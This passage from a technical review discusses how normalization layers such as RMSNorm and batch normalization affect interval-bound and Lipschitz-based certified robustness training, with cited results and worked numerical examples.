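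Xie and Alanwar also measured how loose the bounds were for very small perturbations. They divided the decrease in the certified margin between the classes by the decrease that the true derivatives predict, so a ratio of 1 means no looseness. The ratio was between 508 and 178,000 for ordinary models and between 1.65 and 2.01 after certified training. These ratios cover the whole network, including three applications of RMSNorm, so interval training can evidently find weights for which the normalizations add little looseness.

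One way to do this would be to spread a vector's size evenly over its coordinates. Suppose all $n$ coordinates have the same absolute value $\sqrt q$ and each can change by at most a very small $\varepsilon$. The first output of RMSNorm can then change by at most $(2-2/n)\,\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, while the interval rule gives a bound of $2\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. With 64 coordinates, the interval is only 1.6% too wide, whereas it was 2.3 times too wide for (3, −1, −2, 0), where one coordinate dominates. It is an open question whether the trained models have such even vectors, and later layers can still lose the relations between the outputs.

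These results suggest that certified training with RMSNorm is feasible for small models. Xie and Alanwar did not report a version without the division, so the results do not isolate its effect.

### Lipschitz-based training

Some certified training methods control the network's Lipschitz constant instead of computing intervals, so normalization layers must stay within a limit on how much each layer can stretch the distance between inputs.

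Subtracting a stored mean fits easily, because it shifts all inputs equally and leaves their distances unchanged. Centering a vector's coordinates has a constant of 1 in $\ell_2$ distance and $2-2/n$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Division is harder to include. Batch normalization with stored variances $v_i$ has the constant

$$\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{v_i+\delta}},$$

so one neuron with a small variance determines the constant for the whole layer. Interval bounds avoid this because they scale each neuron separately.

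Folding batch normalization into the preceding weights doesn't change interval bounds, but it can make a Lipschitz bound much tighter. Suppose the weight matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.1, and normalization multiplies the two neurons by 0.5 and 10. The Lipschitz constants of the two layers are 2 and 10, so multiplying them gives a bound of 20. The folded matrix is the identity, whose constant is 1. This kind of cancellation is likely in practice, because a neuron with small weights also tends to have a small variance. A training method that multiplies layer constants should therefore fold first, using the current statistics.

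Another approach builds the limit into every neuron. Each neuron outputs the $\ell_\infty$ distance between its input and a learned vector, which can never change by more than the input does. Shi and colleagues compared their recipe with such a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The network's published verified error was 64.90% after 800 epochs, while their recipe reached 65.03% after 160. When they trained the network for only 160 epochs, its error rose to 68.44%. Adding ordinary batch normalization to such a network would break the built-in limit whenever it multiplied a neuron's output by more than 1.

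Standard layer normalization and RMSNorm fit this approach badly because changing the weights before the normalization cannot lower their global constant of about 316. Training can reduce the gain γ, but bringing the constant down to 1 would require every gain to be at most 0.003, which would also make the layer's normal outputs tiny.
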